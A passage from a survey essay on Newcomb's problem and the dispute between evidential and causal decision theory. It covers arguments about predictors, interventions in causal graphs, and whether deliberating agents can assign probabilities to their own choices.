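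Vassend also asks where the 50% came from. We got it by removing an arrow from a causal graph. If evidentialists can use any probabilities they like, including ones they reach by causal reasoning, they could adopt CDT's probabilities in the lesion example too, and the two theories would no longer differ. This argument is a good reason to think agents need causal knowledge to work out what would happen if they interfered. It supports the principle of intervention more than the principle of opportunism, since it doesn't show that an agent with this knowledge should ignore what its own choice indicates.

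### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

The best-known objection to taking both boxes is the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" When the predictor is reliable, people who take one box win far more on average than people who take both. If CDT is a theory of how to get what you want, its followers seem to do badly.

Causal decision theorists answer with the opportunity defence, as Ahmed (2019) calls it in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*. Most two-boxers faced an empty box, so the most they could have won was $1,000. Most one-boxers faced a full box and could have won $1,001,000. The one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them better options, even though they gave up $1,000 by not taking both boxes.

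Greene thinks some people are wrong to say that the predictor rewards irrationality, since it pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Greene argues that people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should simply accept that rational agents end up poorer here.

Ahmed attacks the opportunity defence with an idea from the free will debate. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people who apparently can't act differently, because someone is ready to step in if they try. In one of Ahmed's examples, Jones can press M to vote for McCain or O to vote for Obama. Black, a neurosurgeon, has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a pattern of activity that always occurs shortly before anyone decides to press M, but can also occur without that decision. If the pattern occurs, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. It doesn't occur, and Jones votes for Obama of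 his own accord. Many philosophers would say that he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

Now suppose Black leaves Jones's brain alone and reprograms the voting machine instead. If the chip detects the pattern, both buttons will record a vote for Obama. Jones has an opportunity to press M, since the chip only observes him, but no opportunity to press M and have the machine record a vote for McCain.

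The final version of the case replaces the votes with money. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to taking one box and pressing O to taking both. Jones presses O, and the chip has detected nothing, so he gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to press M, but no opportunity to press M without getting the million. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get the million and can't use the lack of one as an excuse.

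The conclusion depends on accepting that Jones couldn't have voted for McCain in the first example. A causal decision theorist can deny this. When Jones pressed O, the chip had detected nothing. If we hold his earlier brain state fixed and suppose that he had pressed M instead, Black would not have intervened and Jones would have voted for McCain. By the same reasoning, he could not have won the million in the last example. Ahmed accepts that this position is consistent, but doubts that lacking an opportunity in this sense is always an excuse.

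Ahmed supports the doubt with a case by William MacAskill. The closed box may contain a wish that would save a million dying children, and the other contains a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks we could reasonably blame someone who took both, but this judgment assumes that taking one box was the better choice. The stakes also distort the comparison, because even a causal agent should give up the gum if it slightly suspects that its choice affected the prediction.

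### What should a comparison of winnings hold fixed?

The average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers are the figures EDT uses to evaluate the two acts. If we compare people who faced the same contents, two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead, as CDT predicts. Each side can therefore favor its own theory by choosing the comparison that matches its formula. Sjölander objects that both comparisons are between acts, not decision theories.

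Greene suggests treating the question like a drug trial, in which researchers vary one thing and observe what it affects. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't influence, taking both boxes does better. If we instead vary the decision theory that people follow, starting before the prediction, as Sjölander's policy-maker does, people whose theory recommends one box do better, because the predictor responds to the change. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene concludes that someone can favour one box without accepting EDT.

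The case for testing theories is that being rational shouldn't be a handicap. Among people with the same goals and abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck, we might expect the most rational to do best. Greene draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. On the standard analysis, they should choose at random and would win half the time. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling thought that if a rule succeeds like this, it is rational to follow it, even if no one can derive it from first principles.

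EDT doesn't do best by this standard either. Suppose that before you answer, the psychologist tells you whether he deposited the million. Your choice is then no longer evidence about the deposit, so an evidential agent accepts the $1,000, as a causal agent does. The psychologist foresees this and deposits nothing. People who would refuse the $1,000 even after hearing about the deposit end up richer than both. In the lesion example, by contrast, no decision theory prevents the lesion, and people whose theory lets them smoke do better.

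Greene therefore wants a theory that recommends one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion example, but finds that existing proposals fall short. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to its earlier plans, but this doesn't help a chooser who first hears about the prediction after the predictor has made it. Christopher Meacham's theory tells agents to follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence. On a causal reading, the best strategy depends on whether the prediction has happened yet, and an agent with no evidence has little basis for judging this. Greene mentions functional decision theory as a possible improvement.

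The test excludes cases such as a demon who kills people for believing CDT, since any theory could fail if someone punished people for holding it. Greene also accepts that if the predictor made its forecast before you were born, we can't learn how well your theory works by comparing winnings, because the theory you follow can't have influenced the forecast. EDT would still recommend taking one box in that case.

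Greene's experiment doesn't assume that EDT is right, so it doesn't beg the question in the simplest sense. But it does assume that we should judge an act by the success of the theory that recommends it, and a two-boxer doesn't have to accept that.

### A predictor that could exist

Several philosophers have dismissed Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Neal argues that intuitions about it go wrong because nobody explains how the predictor works, and describes a predictor that needs only ordinary statistics. It sorts people into groups and bases its predictions on the proportion of one-boxers in each group.

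Suppose that out of every 1,000 people, 800 belong to a group that contains 40 one-boxers, and 200 belong to a group that contains 110. A predictor that forecasts two boxes for everyone in the first group and one box for everyone in the second will correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one box for a random 13.9% of the first group, it will correctly predict 77% of each. That is far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree.

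The difficult part is finding out what people would do, since their answers to a hypothetical question may not match their behaviour when a million dollars is at stake. Neal's predictor would have to be unscrupulous, putting a sample of people through what they believed was the real problem, with faked evidence of the predictor's accuracy. It would then adjust the accuracy it announced until it found a figure it could achieve, and from then on it could tell participants the truth.

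Participants must also believe that this accuracy applies to them. Neal discusses a story by Viger and colleagues in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so before she chooses she can work out that the closed box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so under EDT she should take both. A competent predictor would keep its categories secret or use traits that people don't know about themselves, such as brain volume.

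People will still know things about themselves that the predictor doesn't. In one of Neal's calculations, a predictor is right 70% of the time overall, and a participant knows that he has a trait that only a fifth of people share. He should estimate the predictor's accuracy in his own case at about 56%, which is still enough for the two theories to disagree. If he had strong opinions about how people like him choose, his estimate could fall below 50%, and the problem would no longer be Newcomb's.

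The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried something similar in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. There was no such program, and the prize was worth only about a dollar. But the researchers later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly. That figure is probably too high, because they tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to find it.

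### One prediction for everyone

In Neal's next case, the predictor makes one prediction about a whole population instead of predicting each person's choice. It estimates whether most people would take one box, and fills everyone's closed box if they would. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and you learn that 80% of them would make the same choice, but not which choice that is. If you start with no opinion about which it is and consider yourself typical, your own choice should make you 80% confident that the majority would choose the same way. Under EDT, the expected value of taking one box is then $800,000, and the expected value of taking both is $201,000.

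In this *impersonal* version, the closed boxes in Toronto are either all full or all empty. In both cases the two-boxers there leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, so no one-boxer can ask a two-boxer from the same city why he isn't rich.

The taunt applies again if we combine results from many cities. Suppose that 80% of people take one box in half the cities, and 80% take both in the other half. In every city, the two-boxers get $1,000 more than the one-boxers. But across all the cities, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000, because most one-boxers live in cities where the boxes are full. An evidentialist can say that the combined figures are the relevant ones for someone who doesn't know which kind of city he lives in. But taking one box doesn't move anyone to a city where the boxes are full, and this is easier to see here than in the original problem.

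Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to this case than to the original problem, because each player's choice is evidence of what people like them tend to do, not a prediction about the other player in particular. Very little evidence is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. If a player initially thinks that cooperation and defection are equally common, EDT recommends that she cooperate unless she already knows as much as she would learn from observing about 1,000 choices. Neal sides with CDT and would defect.

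For the personal version, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and family ties. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but you don't know how. Any number of these differences might have influenced both your choice and the earlier choices the predictor learned from. Neal argues that if you knew the exact connections, you would see that you should take both boxes, just as you should smoke in the lesion example. This holds whatever the connections are, so you should take both boxes even if you don't know them.

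The last step repeats the silent friend's advice, so Ahmed's reply to Pollock applies here too. Neal adds an explanation of why one-boxing is tempting. A lesion is easier to picture than a tangle of shared influences. Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice, even though they would defect if they knew it, whatever it was. Neal suspects that uncertainty has the same effect on people facing the two boxes.

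### A predictor that simulates the chooser

Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal thinks that a predictor could never achieve an accuracy of, say, 99.99% using statistics about groups, since a decision might depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. The predictor would have to scan your brain and simulate your thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists believe, the simulation would be conscious too. It would experience the decision just as you do, so you couldn't tell whether you were the person or the simulation.

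This changes what your choice would cause. If you are the real person, the boxes are already full or empty, and taking only one loses you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Suppose you think the two possibilities are equally likely, and that even as a simulation you would want the real person to get the money. The causal advantage of taking one box is then

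½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

so CDT itself recommends one box. Dominance no longer settles the matter, because taking both is better if you are real and taking one is better if you are simulated. The probabilities needn't be equal, either. Taking one box has the higher expected value as long as you think there is more than about a 0.1% chance that you are the simulation.

Neal concludes that CDT correctly recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses statistics and one box when it uses a conscious simulation. If that is right, the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is no evidence for EDT. But the argument relies on several assumptions. A simulation that cared only about itself would have no reason to care what the real boxes contained, so a chooser who cares only about themselves should decide as if they were the real person and, by CDT, take both.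 As Neal acknowledges, it may also be impossible to simulate a human this accurately, because quantum physics rules out perfect copies and small errors could change a decision. And if a predictor could reach 99.99% accuracy without creating anything conscious, you would know that you were the real person, and under CDT you should again take both boxes.

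## Is a choice really an intervention?

CDT's recommendation against Neal's predictors depends on what the choice causes. Glymour and Meek suggested in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that the whole dispute between EDT and CDT also rests on a causal question. On their account, both camps can use EDT's formula, which maximises conditional expected utility, and they differ only over what to condition on. Evidential decision theorists condition on the act, while causal decision theorists condition on an intervention that brings the act about. An agent who regards its decisions as interventions should therefore follow CDT's advice, and an agent who doesn't should follow EDT's. Glymour and Meek don't say that either kind of agent is always right.

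### Adding the intervention to the graph

Newcomb's problem needs a graph with three variables, with arrows from the agent's character to the agent's choice and to the prediction. Suppose that half of all people are one-boxers by character and half are two-boxers, that the predictor reads character perfectly, and that 90% of each group choose in character. Then 90% of the people who take one box find the million in it.

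As in the smoking example, we can add a variable for the intervention. It has an arrow to the choice, no arrow from character, and three settings. When it is off, people choose as before. The other two settings make the person take one box or both, whatever their character. Someone whom the intervention made take one box is as likely to be a two-boxer by character as anyone else, so the chance that their closed box is full is only 50%. Conditioning on the intervention therefore gives an expected $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, the same as the imagined coin toss.

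This calculation moves from a causal claim (character doesn't influence the intervention) to an evidential one (the intervention is no evidence of character). This step assumes the *causal Markov condition*: given its direct causes, each variable is probabilistically independent of everything it doesn't affect. The intervention has no causes in the graph, so it is independent of character and of the prediction. Under this condition, two variables can be correlated only if one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we already know something about an effect they share. The condition is plausible only for graphs that include all the common causes of their variables.

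Stern points out that because Glymour and Meek treat the intervention variable as actually switched off, its other two settings have a probability of zero. The conditional probability of the million given an intervention then has a denominator of zero, so EDT's formula is undefined. We could stipulate a probability under an intervention, as Dawid does with his regimes, but this would no longer be EDT's formula. EDT's formula therefore applies only if the agent thinks it might really be intervening.

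That is hard to believe in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor can't predict an agent who is intervening. According to Stern, a two-boxer could respond that only interventions are genuine choices, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should admit that it probably isn't intervening, but decide what to do on the assumption that it is. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern says the view is attractive because a two-boxer no longer has to deny that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off. Intervening to take both boxes leaves the agent better off, on average, than intervening to take one.

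### Choices with no independent cause

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz objects that there may be no intervention to condition on. An intervention on a choice is one of the causes that a causal model leaves out and groups into the choice's error term, and it must be independent of the causes that the model includes. Suppose an agent's character fully determines its choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because its evidence about character is imperfect. The prediction then has an error term but the choice has none, so an intervention on the choice is impossible in the technical sense.

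The agent still has to decide what to do. Schwarz gives the example of robots, which face decisions even though almost nobody thinks they have a will that escapes all prior causes. Many people study decision theory to program robots, and a theory that assumed such a will would be useless for this purpose.

The word "intervention" makes the difficulty easy to miss, because in everyday English anyone who does something on purpose intervenes. Huber points out in *Intervening is Conditioning* that a decision-maker often knows that she brings about her act all by herself. In one sense this is true of the robot, because its own deliberation produces its act. But its deliberation may still depend on its character, and the calculation above requires a cause that doesn't depend on the robot's character.

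Schwarz also argues that even where an act has an independent cause, that cause may have nothing to do with the agent's decision. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in people's muscles sometimes make them take one box, whatever their character. These fluctuations meet the technical definition of an intervention. An agent who conditioned on them would get the same results as CDT, because a muscle spasm is no evidence about character. The objection is that the agent would be evaluating spasms, which it can't control and which don't respond to its beliefs or desires, rather than its own options.

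### Agents who are unsure whether they are intervening

Pearl thinks it is common sense for agents to regard themselves as intervening whenever they make a decision. In *Decision and Intervention* (2019), Stern argues that some agents should be certain they are not intervening and that others should be unsure whether they are. He developed the argument in his dissertation, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016).

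In Stern's first case, the predictor is right in every possible case, not just in every case so far. If something could change the choice without changing the prediction, the predictor would be wrong in some possible case. So nothing can, and the agent should be certain that it isn't intervening. The same is true if the predictor is right 95% of the time and its errors are pure chance. Every choice then has a 95% chance of matching the prediction, and the agent can't make itself an exception. It is also true if the errors have a cause outside the agent's control, such as sudden changes in air pressure. Stern thinks EDT is right to recommend taking one box in these cases.

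Stern follows the philosopher Michael Dummett in thinking that these agents have a decision to make, though some philosophers would deny it. Someone wavering between one box and two doesn't yet know which she will take, but she knows she will take whichever she decides on. Even if she learned that her choice was settled long ago, she would still have to decide.

Stern also describes people who should be unsure whether they can intervene. Of 100 people who face the boxes, ten have temporarily received a will that no prior cause determines, and none of the ten knows it. The predictor is always right about the other 90 and right half the time about these ten, so it is right 95% of the time overall. Each of the 100 should be 10% confident that they can intervene.

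An obvious way to handle such uncertainty is to evaluate each act twice, once as an intervention and once as an ordinary event, and to take a weighted average. If C is the agent's confidence that it is intervening, then

U(x) = C × EU(x if intervening) + (1 − C) × EU(x if not intervening)

Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it is intervening. It thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time about people who aren't intervening, and it initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there.

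| | Intervening (60%) | Not intervening (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $500,000 | $900,000 | $660,000 |
| Take both boxes | $501,000 | $101,000 | $341,000 |

The agent should take one box, even though it thinks it is probably intervening. If it is intervening, taking one box loses it $1,000, but if it isn't, taking one box is worth $799,000 more. Taking both boxes is better only if the agent is more than about 99.9% confident that it is intervening. In the smoking lesion example, the two differences are closer in size. With the same 60% confidence, smoking is worth 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × (−17.5) = −9.4 and abstaining is worth about −11.5, so the agent should smoke. It should abstain only if its confidence is below about 50%.

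### Why the weighted average fails

The formula treats not intervening as a single possibility, but a choice can depend on some factors in a graph and not on others. Stern's example is Moriah, who wants to make her skin yellowish for a Halloween zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. Some children are also weirdly obsessed with Halloween, which leads them to colour their skin and leads their classmates to ostracise them. Moriah doesn't know whether she has either the deficiency or the obsession. She is sure the deficiency wouldn't influence her decision, but thinks the obsession might.

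Stern gives no figures, but suppose that fatigue affects 20% of all children, 50% of those with yellowish skin and 10% of the rest, and that the percentages for ostracism are the same. The costume is worth 10 to Moriah, and fatigue and ostracism are worth −40 each. If she is 60% confident that she is intervening, the weighted average puts her risk of fatigue at

- 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32% if she colours her skin
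- 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16% if she doesn't.

The figures for ostracism are the same. Colouring her skin therefore adds 16 percentage points to each risk, for a total expected loss of 6.4 + 6.4 = 12.8. That is more than the costume is worth, so according to the formula, she should not colour her skin. But half of this loss comes from fatigue, and she already knows that her decision is no sign of an iron deficiency.

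Stern's solution is to include the agent's intention in the graph and to consider each way it might be connected to the other variables. His formula is

U(x) = Σ P(K) × V(I_x and K)

where I_x is the intention to do x and K is a causal hypothesis, made up of a graph and the chances that go with it. He calls this *generalised interventionist decision theory*. It resembles Lewis's formula, since the weights on the hypotheses are the same for every act. Within a hypothesis, though, the intention counts as evidence of whatever influences it.

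Moriah assigns 60% probability to the hypothesis that nothing in the graph influences her intention, 40% to the hypothesis that an obsession with Halloween does, and none to the hypothesis that iron deficiency does. Her risk of fatigue is then 20% whatever she decides. Suppose that, if the obsession does influence her intention, the intention is as strong a sign of ostracism as yellowish skin. In that case, her risk of ostracism is still 32% if she colours her skin and 16% if she doesn't. Her expected loss from colouring her skin falls to 6.4, and she should wear the costume. In the Newcomb example, only character could influence the choice, so the new formula gives the same $660,000 and $341,000 as the old one.

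Whether an intention is an intervention also depends on what the causal graph includes. Moriah's intention is an intervention in a graph of iron, skin colour and fatigue, but it may not be one in a graph that adds the obsession. In a complete causal graph of the universe, no intention could be an intervention, because the graph would omit no causes. Stern thinks his theory handles this better than its rivals, since it lets agents' confidence that they are intervening vary with the graph.

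The theory conflicts with the near-consensus about the smoking lesion. According to Stern, a smoker who thinks the lesion may be influencing her decision has some reason to abstain. He suggests that people overlook this because they think about their own choices as a legislator would. Imposing a smoking ban on a population would be an intervention and would not prevent cancer, so people conclude that banning themselves from smoking is pointless.

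A causal decision theorist can explain the consensus without supposing that people are confused. The smoker is unsure whether the lesion influences her decision, but either way smoking gives her 10 units of enjoyment and doesn't cause cancer. Stern answers that if she isn't intervening, choosing to smoke raises the objective probability of cancer. But it does so only in the way that a falling barometer raises the probability of a storm, and a causal decision theorist doesn't think such correlations are reasons to act.

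### Objective chances and the agent's confidence

Glymour and Meek's proposal can run into trouble even when an agent is certain that it is intervening. The causal Markov condition is plausible for objective probabilities, but the probabilities in EDT's formula are the agent's degrees of belief. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern shows how the condition can fail for degrees of belief even when it holds for objective probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans on July 31 and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai the same day. Another puts both chances at 40%. Both treat the two events as independent. You know that one of them is right about both chances, but you have no idea which, so you are 60% confident of bad air in Shanghai.

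On July 31 you see rain in New Orleans. The first forecaster gave rain twice the probability that the second did, so you should now be two-thirds confident that the first is right. Your confidence in bad air in Shanghai rises to ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 40%, or about 67%. The rain is evidence about the air in Shanghai, although you are certain that neither affects the other and that they have no common cause.

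Stern notes that the example doesn't depend on a hidden common cause in the weather, since it works just as well if we replace the air in Shanghai with a European team winning the next World Cup. One could also respond by keeping the two forecasts separate instead of averaging them, so that the events remain independent in each. Stern thinks this is sometimes reasonable, but not for someone who has a definite opinion about how likely each forecast is to be right. For example, someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed can reasonably be 75% confident of heads.

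Schwarz gives a version with a choice. An agent is deciding whether to smoke, and is certain that intervening to smoke has no causal connection to its future health. It is unsure about the chances, however. On one hypothesis, it has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of staying healthy. On the other, both chances are 10%. The agent considers the hypotheses equally likely, so it starts out 50% confident that it will stay healthy. Conditional on intervening to smoke, it is 90% confident in the first hypothesis, and its confidence in staying healthy is

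0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

The figure is 18% conditional on intervening not to smoke. So the agent has a strong reason to smoke because of the news it would bring, even though it conditions on interventions as Glymour and Meek propose.

Lewis's approach avoids this result. If the agent evaluates each act separately under the two hypotheses and keeps each hypothesis's weight at one half, its confidence in staying healthy is 50% for both acts. An earlier theory of Stern's does this and also treats acts as interventions. Schwarz thought treating them as interventions was redundant, because Lewis's formula already recommends taking both boxes if "the box is full" and "the box is empty" are separate hypotheses.

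Schwarz withdrew part of this claim in *IDT again*, after talking to Stern. Causal modellers usually rule out arrows that make no difference to the probabilities. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the box is full, the arrow from the prediction to the contents makes no difference, and the graph breaks this rule. A standard causal model therefore has to treat Newcomb's problem as one hypothesis, in which the choice is still evidence about the contents. Schwarz came to doubt that even Stern's earlier theory would recommend taking both boxes, since the agent should expect the predictor to have foreseen its decision. This is a problem for using standard causal graphs as dependency hypotheses, but Lewis's own theory doesn't require that.

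### Must a genuine choice have equal chances?

Stern looks for a way to keep EDT's formula, and finds it in a simple fact about averages. In the weather example, rain was evidence about Shanghai only because the forecasters disagreed about how likely rain was. Suppose instead that X and Y are independent on every hypothesis and that every hypothesis gives X the same probability, c. If the agent's confidence in hypothesis i is w_i, then

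P(X and Y) = Σ w_i × c × P_i(Y) = c × P(Y)

so X and Y are independent in the agent's beliefs too. If X is an intervention, then choosing it tells the agent nothing about which hypothesis is true.

Stern considers two conditions on genuine choices that would guarantee this. Under *chance transparency*, the agent is certain of its chance of choosing each option. This condition is less strange than it sounds, because some philosophers of action think we know what we are about to do without observing ourselves. Under *chance indifference*, all the options have the same chance, so each of two options has a 50% chance. The idea is that a choice isn't fully yours if the chances already favour one option.

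Transparency would be enough for ordinary decisions. Stern finds indifference attractive because it might also handle foreknowledge, such as that provided by a crystal ball. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extends Glymour and Meek's approach to crystal balls. News about the outcome can make one option more likely than the other, and the agent would then have no genuine choice by the standard of indifference.

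The equal-chance condition is hard to meet, because people's genes, upbringing and personality dispose them to choose in particular ways. If a shopkeeper is so honest that there is a 99% chance she will return a lost wallet, then returning it is not a genuine choice under this condition. Good reasoning also makes the chances unequal, since an agent who reliably sees that $10 is better than $5 is almost certain to take the $10. The better an agent is at deciding, the fewer genuine choices it has, so a decision theory that applies only to genuine choices would rarely apply to a good reasoner.

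Stern argues that the condition would let a causal decision theorist keep EDT's formula, but he doesn't claim that the condition is true. He accepts that it may be too demanding, in which case he thinks the interventionist approach may provide a new argument against CDT's recommendations.

### A rule for evaluating acts

That argument would succeed only if CDT depended on choices really being interventions. Under the principle of intervention, an agent evaluates an option *as if* something from outside had set it, even if the agent knows that nothing from outside will. A doctor who gives a drug to her sickest patients is not intervening in the technical sense, because their illness influences her prescriptions. She can still use the results of a randomised trial to estimate what the drug would do for them, even though she doesn't prescribe it at random.

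The principle is often false as a description of choices, but as a rule for evaluating them it avoids the problems that Stern's conditions create. Schwarz's robot can follow it, and so can someone facing a perfect predictor. The agent who was 60% confident that it was intervening no longer needs that probability, because taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whether it is intervening or not.

How well the rule works depends on the agent's causal model. If being forced to act has effects of its own, like the stress of the forced smokers, the figures for an outside intervention will be wrong for someone deciding for herself. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) start with models that only assign each action a probability distribution over outcomes, then examine what further assumptions, especially about symmetry, could justify representing actions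 as interventions.

Treating the principle as a rule also means giving up Glymour and Meek's hope that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree only about causes. They could both be certain that the agent isn't intervening, accept the same graph, and still recommend different acts. The evidentialist can fairly ask why anyone should calculate as if something they believe to be false were true. The causal decision theorist would answer that the calculation isolates what the act would bring about, which is what an agent should care about when choosing. That is a claim about rationality, and it doesn't follow from the causal Markov condition.

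## What can an agent know about its own choice while making it?

Several of the calculations so far used agents' probabilities for their own acts. Under the $5,000 rule, CDT's advice depended on how likely the agent thought it was that it would take one box, and in Vassend's argument the computer owner had some chance of tinkering. Some philosophers think an agent can't reasonably assign a probability to an act while it is still deciding whether to perform it. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. If the view is right, a decision theory may rely on probabilities that no deliberating agent has.

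### Two versions of the thesis

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two claims:

- *Weak thesis*: an agent who is choosing among options gives none of them a probability of zero or one.
- *Strong thesis*: an agent who is choosing among options gives them no probabilities at all.

Most defenders apply these claims only to the options the agent is choosing among now. The agent can still predict other people's choices and its own later ones.

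Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends both theses but amends the weak one, because an event with probability zero can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads will not settle at one half is zero, yet this could happen. In Levi's version of the weak thesis, each option must therefore remain a serious possibility, meaning that it is consistent with everything the agent is certain of. The agent may still be certain that it will take one of the options.

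The strong thesis goes back to *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (Spohn 1977), which requires that a decision model contain no probabilities for the acts under choice. One of Spohn's reasons is that these probabilities would not affect the choice, since the agent picks the act it likes best, however probable that act was. Spohn admits that people say things like "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter". He takes this to mean that a good reason to wear shorts, such as a heatwave or an offer of 1,000 marks, is unlikely to arise. The remark is out of place once the speaker has to decide whether to put the shorts on.

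Spohn's rule also covers events that the agent's act is evidence about. For any event E that is more probable given act A than without it, the laws of probability imply

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is 50% confident that the million is there, and thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice it makes. By the formula, the agent's probability for taking one box is then (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 50%. An agent that holds both opinions must therefore have a probability for its own act.

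Although the usual definition of P(S | A), which EDT uses, divides by P(A), Rabinowicz points out that an agent could have the conditional probability without having P(A), as long as its opinions could be completed in a consistent way. CDT can do without the unconditional probability of the million in the original problem, but needs it under the $5,000 rule. Spohn's rule forbids that probability, so CDT would then give no recommendation. Levi concludes that the theories to survive are those that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, without any probability for the option itself. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, replies that nothing in CDT forces agents to predict their own acts. Its formulas don't require this, but an agent who has opinions about both the million and the predictor's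 accuracy has implicitly made a prediction.

### Betting on your own act

The main argument for the strong thesis starts from the idea that a probability is a betting rate. If you are 45% confident that it will rain, you should be willing to pay up to 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does.

Suppose a woman is choosing between a concert, worth 10 to her, and a lecture, worth 6. Someone offers her a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she goes to the lecture. She should buy it and go to the lecture, because the net gain of 5 raises the lecture's value to 11. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but raises the lecture's value only to 8, so she should refuse it and go to the concert. Spohn concluded that willingness to bet on an act depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so the act has no betting rate.

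Levi considers bets on the option an agent prefers. Suppose she prefers a concert to a lecture, and a betting ticket pays 5 if she goes to the concert. She can go to either event with or without the ticket. At any price below 5, buying the ticket and going to the concert is the best of these four options, and at a price of exactly 5 it is no worse than going to the concert without a ticket. She would therefore pay up to 5 for the ticket, so her betting rate for the concert is 5/5, or 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will go to the concert. By the weak thesis, the lecture is then no longer an option.

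The same reasoning applies to every decision, so an agent could only ever have options that were rational to take. Levi sees no contradiction in this, but the principles of rational choice would then never rule anything out. To keep them useful, he gives up assigning probabilities to the acts an agent is choosing between.

Rabinowicz objects that the woman has shown only that she would buy the ticket *and* go to the concert. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he shouldn't be willing to accelerate. Likewise, if the woman has any doubt about going, she shouldn't pay 5 for a ticket that pays at most 5.

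Levi answers that there is no room for this doubt, because she can simply choose to buy the ticket and go to the concert. To consider the bet on its own, we would have to imagine that she no longer controls which event she attends. She could then have a betting rate, but she would be predicting which event she attends instead of deliberating about it.

Both philosophers end up agreeing that ordinary bets can't measure a deliberating agent's confidence in its own acts. According to Rabinowicz, this is because offering a bet changes how likely the act is, much as a cold thermometer cools the water it is measuring. He concludes that we should stop equating probabilities with betting rates. He also describes an arrangement that would avoid the problem. The woman agrees to either buy or sell a ticket at a fixed price, and the other party decides which. She has no idea which it will be, so the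 agreement gives her no extra reason to go to either event. Suppose she is 80% confident that she will go to the concert. A ticket that pays 5 if she does is then worth 4 to her. At a price of 3 she might have to sell, and at a price of 5 she might have to buy, with an expected loss of 1 in each case. If she wants to avoid the worst expected result, she will agree only to a price of 4, which reveals her 80% confidence. Rabinowicz concedes that people are rarely completely uncertain about what the other party will do.

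Levi considers a probability useless if it can't help to evaluate options. Rabinowicz replies that it could save effort, since an agent need not spend long on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to take. Such probabilities also help to explain why some deliberations are unstable, as when leaning towards one act makes another look better. And someone who had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today still has that evidence when she starts to deliberate, and there seems to be no reason for her to discard it. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) likewise rejects the main arguments for the thesis and suggests many possible uses for these probabilities.

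Rabinowicz has the stronger argument. Levi's argument depends on equating confidence with willingness to bet, and the two clearly differ for an agent who is deliberating.

### Being certain and still having to decide

The weak thesis doesn't depend on bets. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues against the view, which many people find plausible, that you have nothing left to decide if you are certain what you will do.

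She starts from the idea that predictions and decisions answer different questions. You might predict that you will lose a match because your opponent is stronger, or decide to lose it to save energy. You expect to lose in both cases, but evidence about your opponent helps answer whether you *will* lose, while the value of saving energy helps answer whether *to* lose.

Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that can control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. Believing this isn't enough to make you walk. If the neuroscientists want you to walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk, and you will decide by considering what is good about walking, not the evidence that you will do it. The prediction can still be one of your reasons, since you might set off early because you expect to end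 up walking anyway and don't want to wait.

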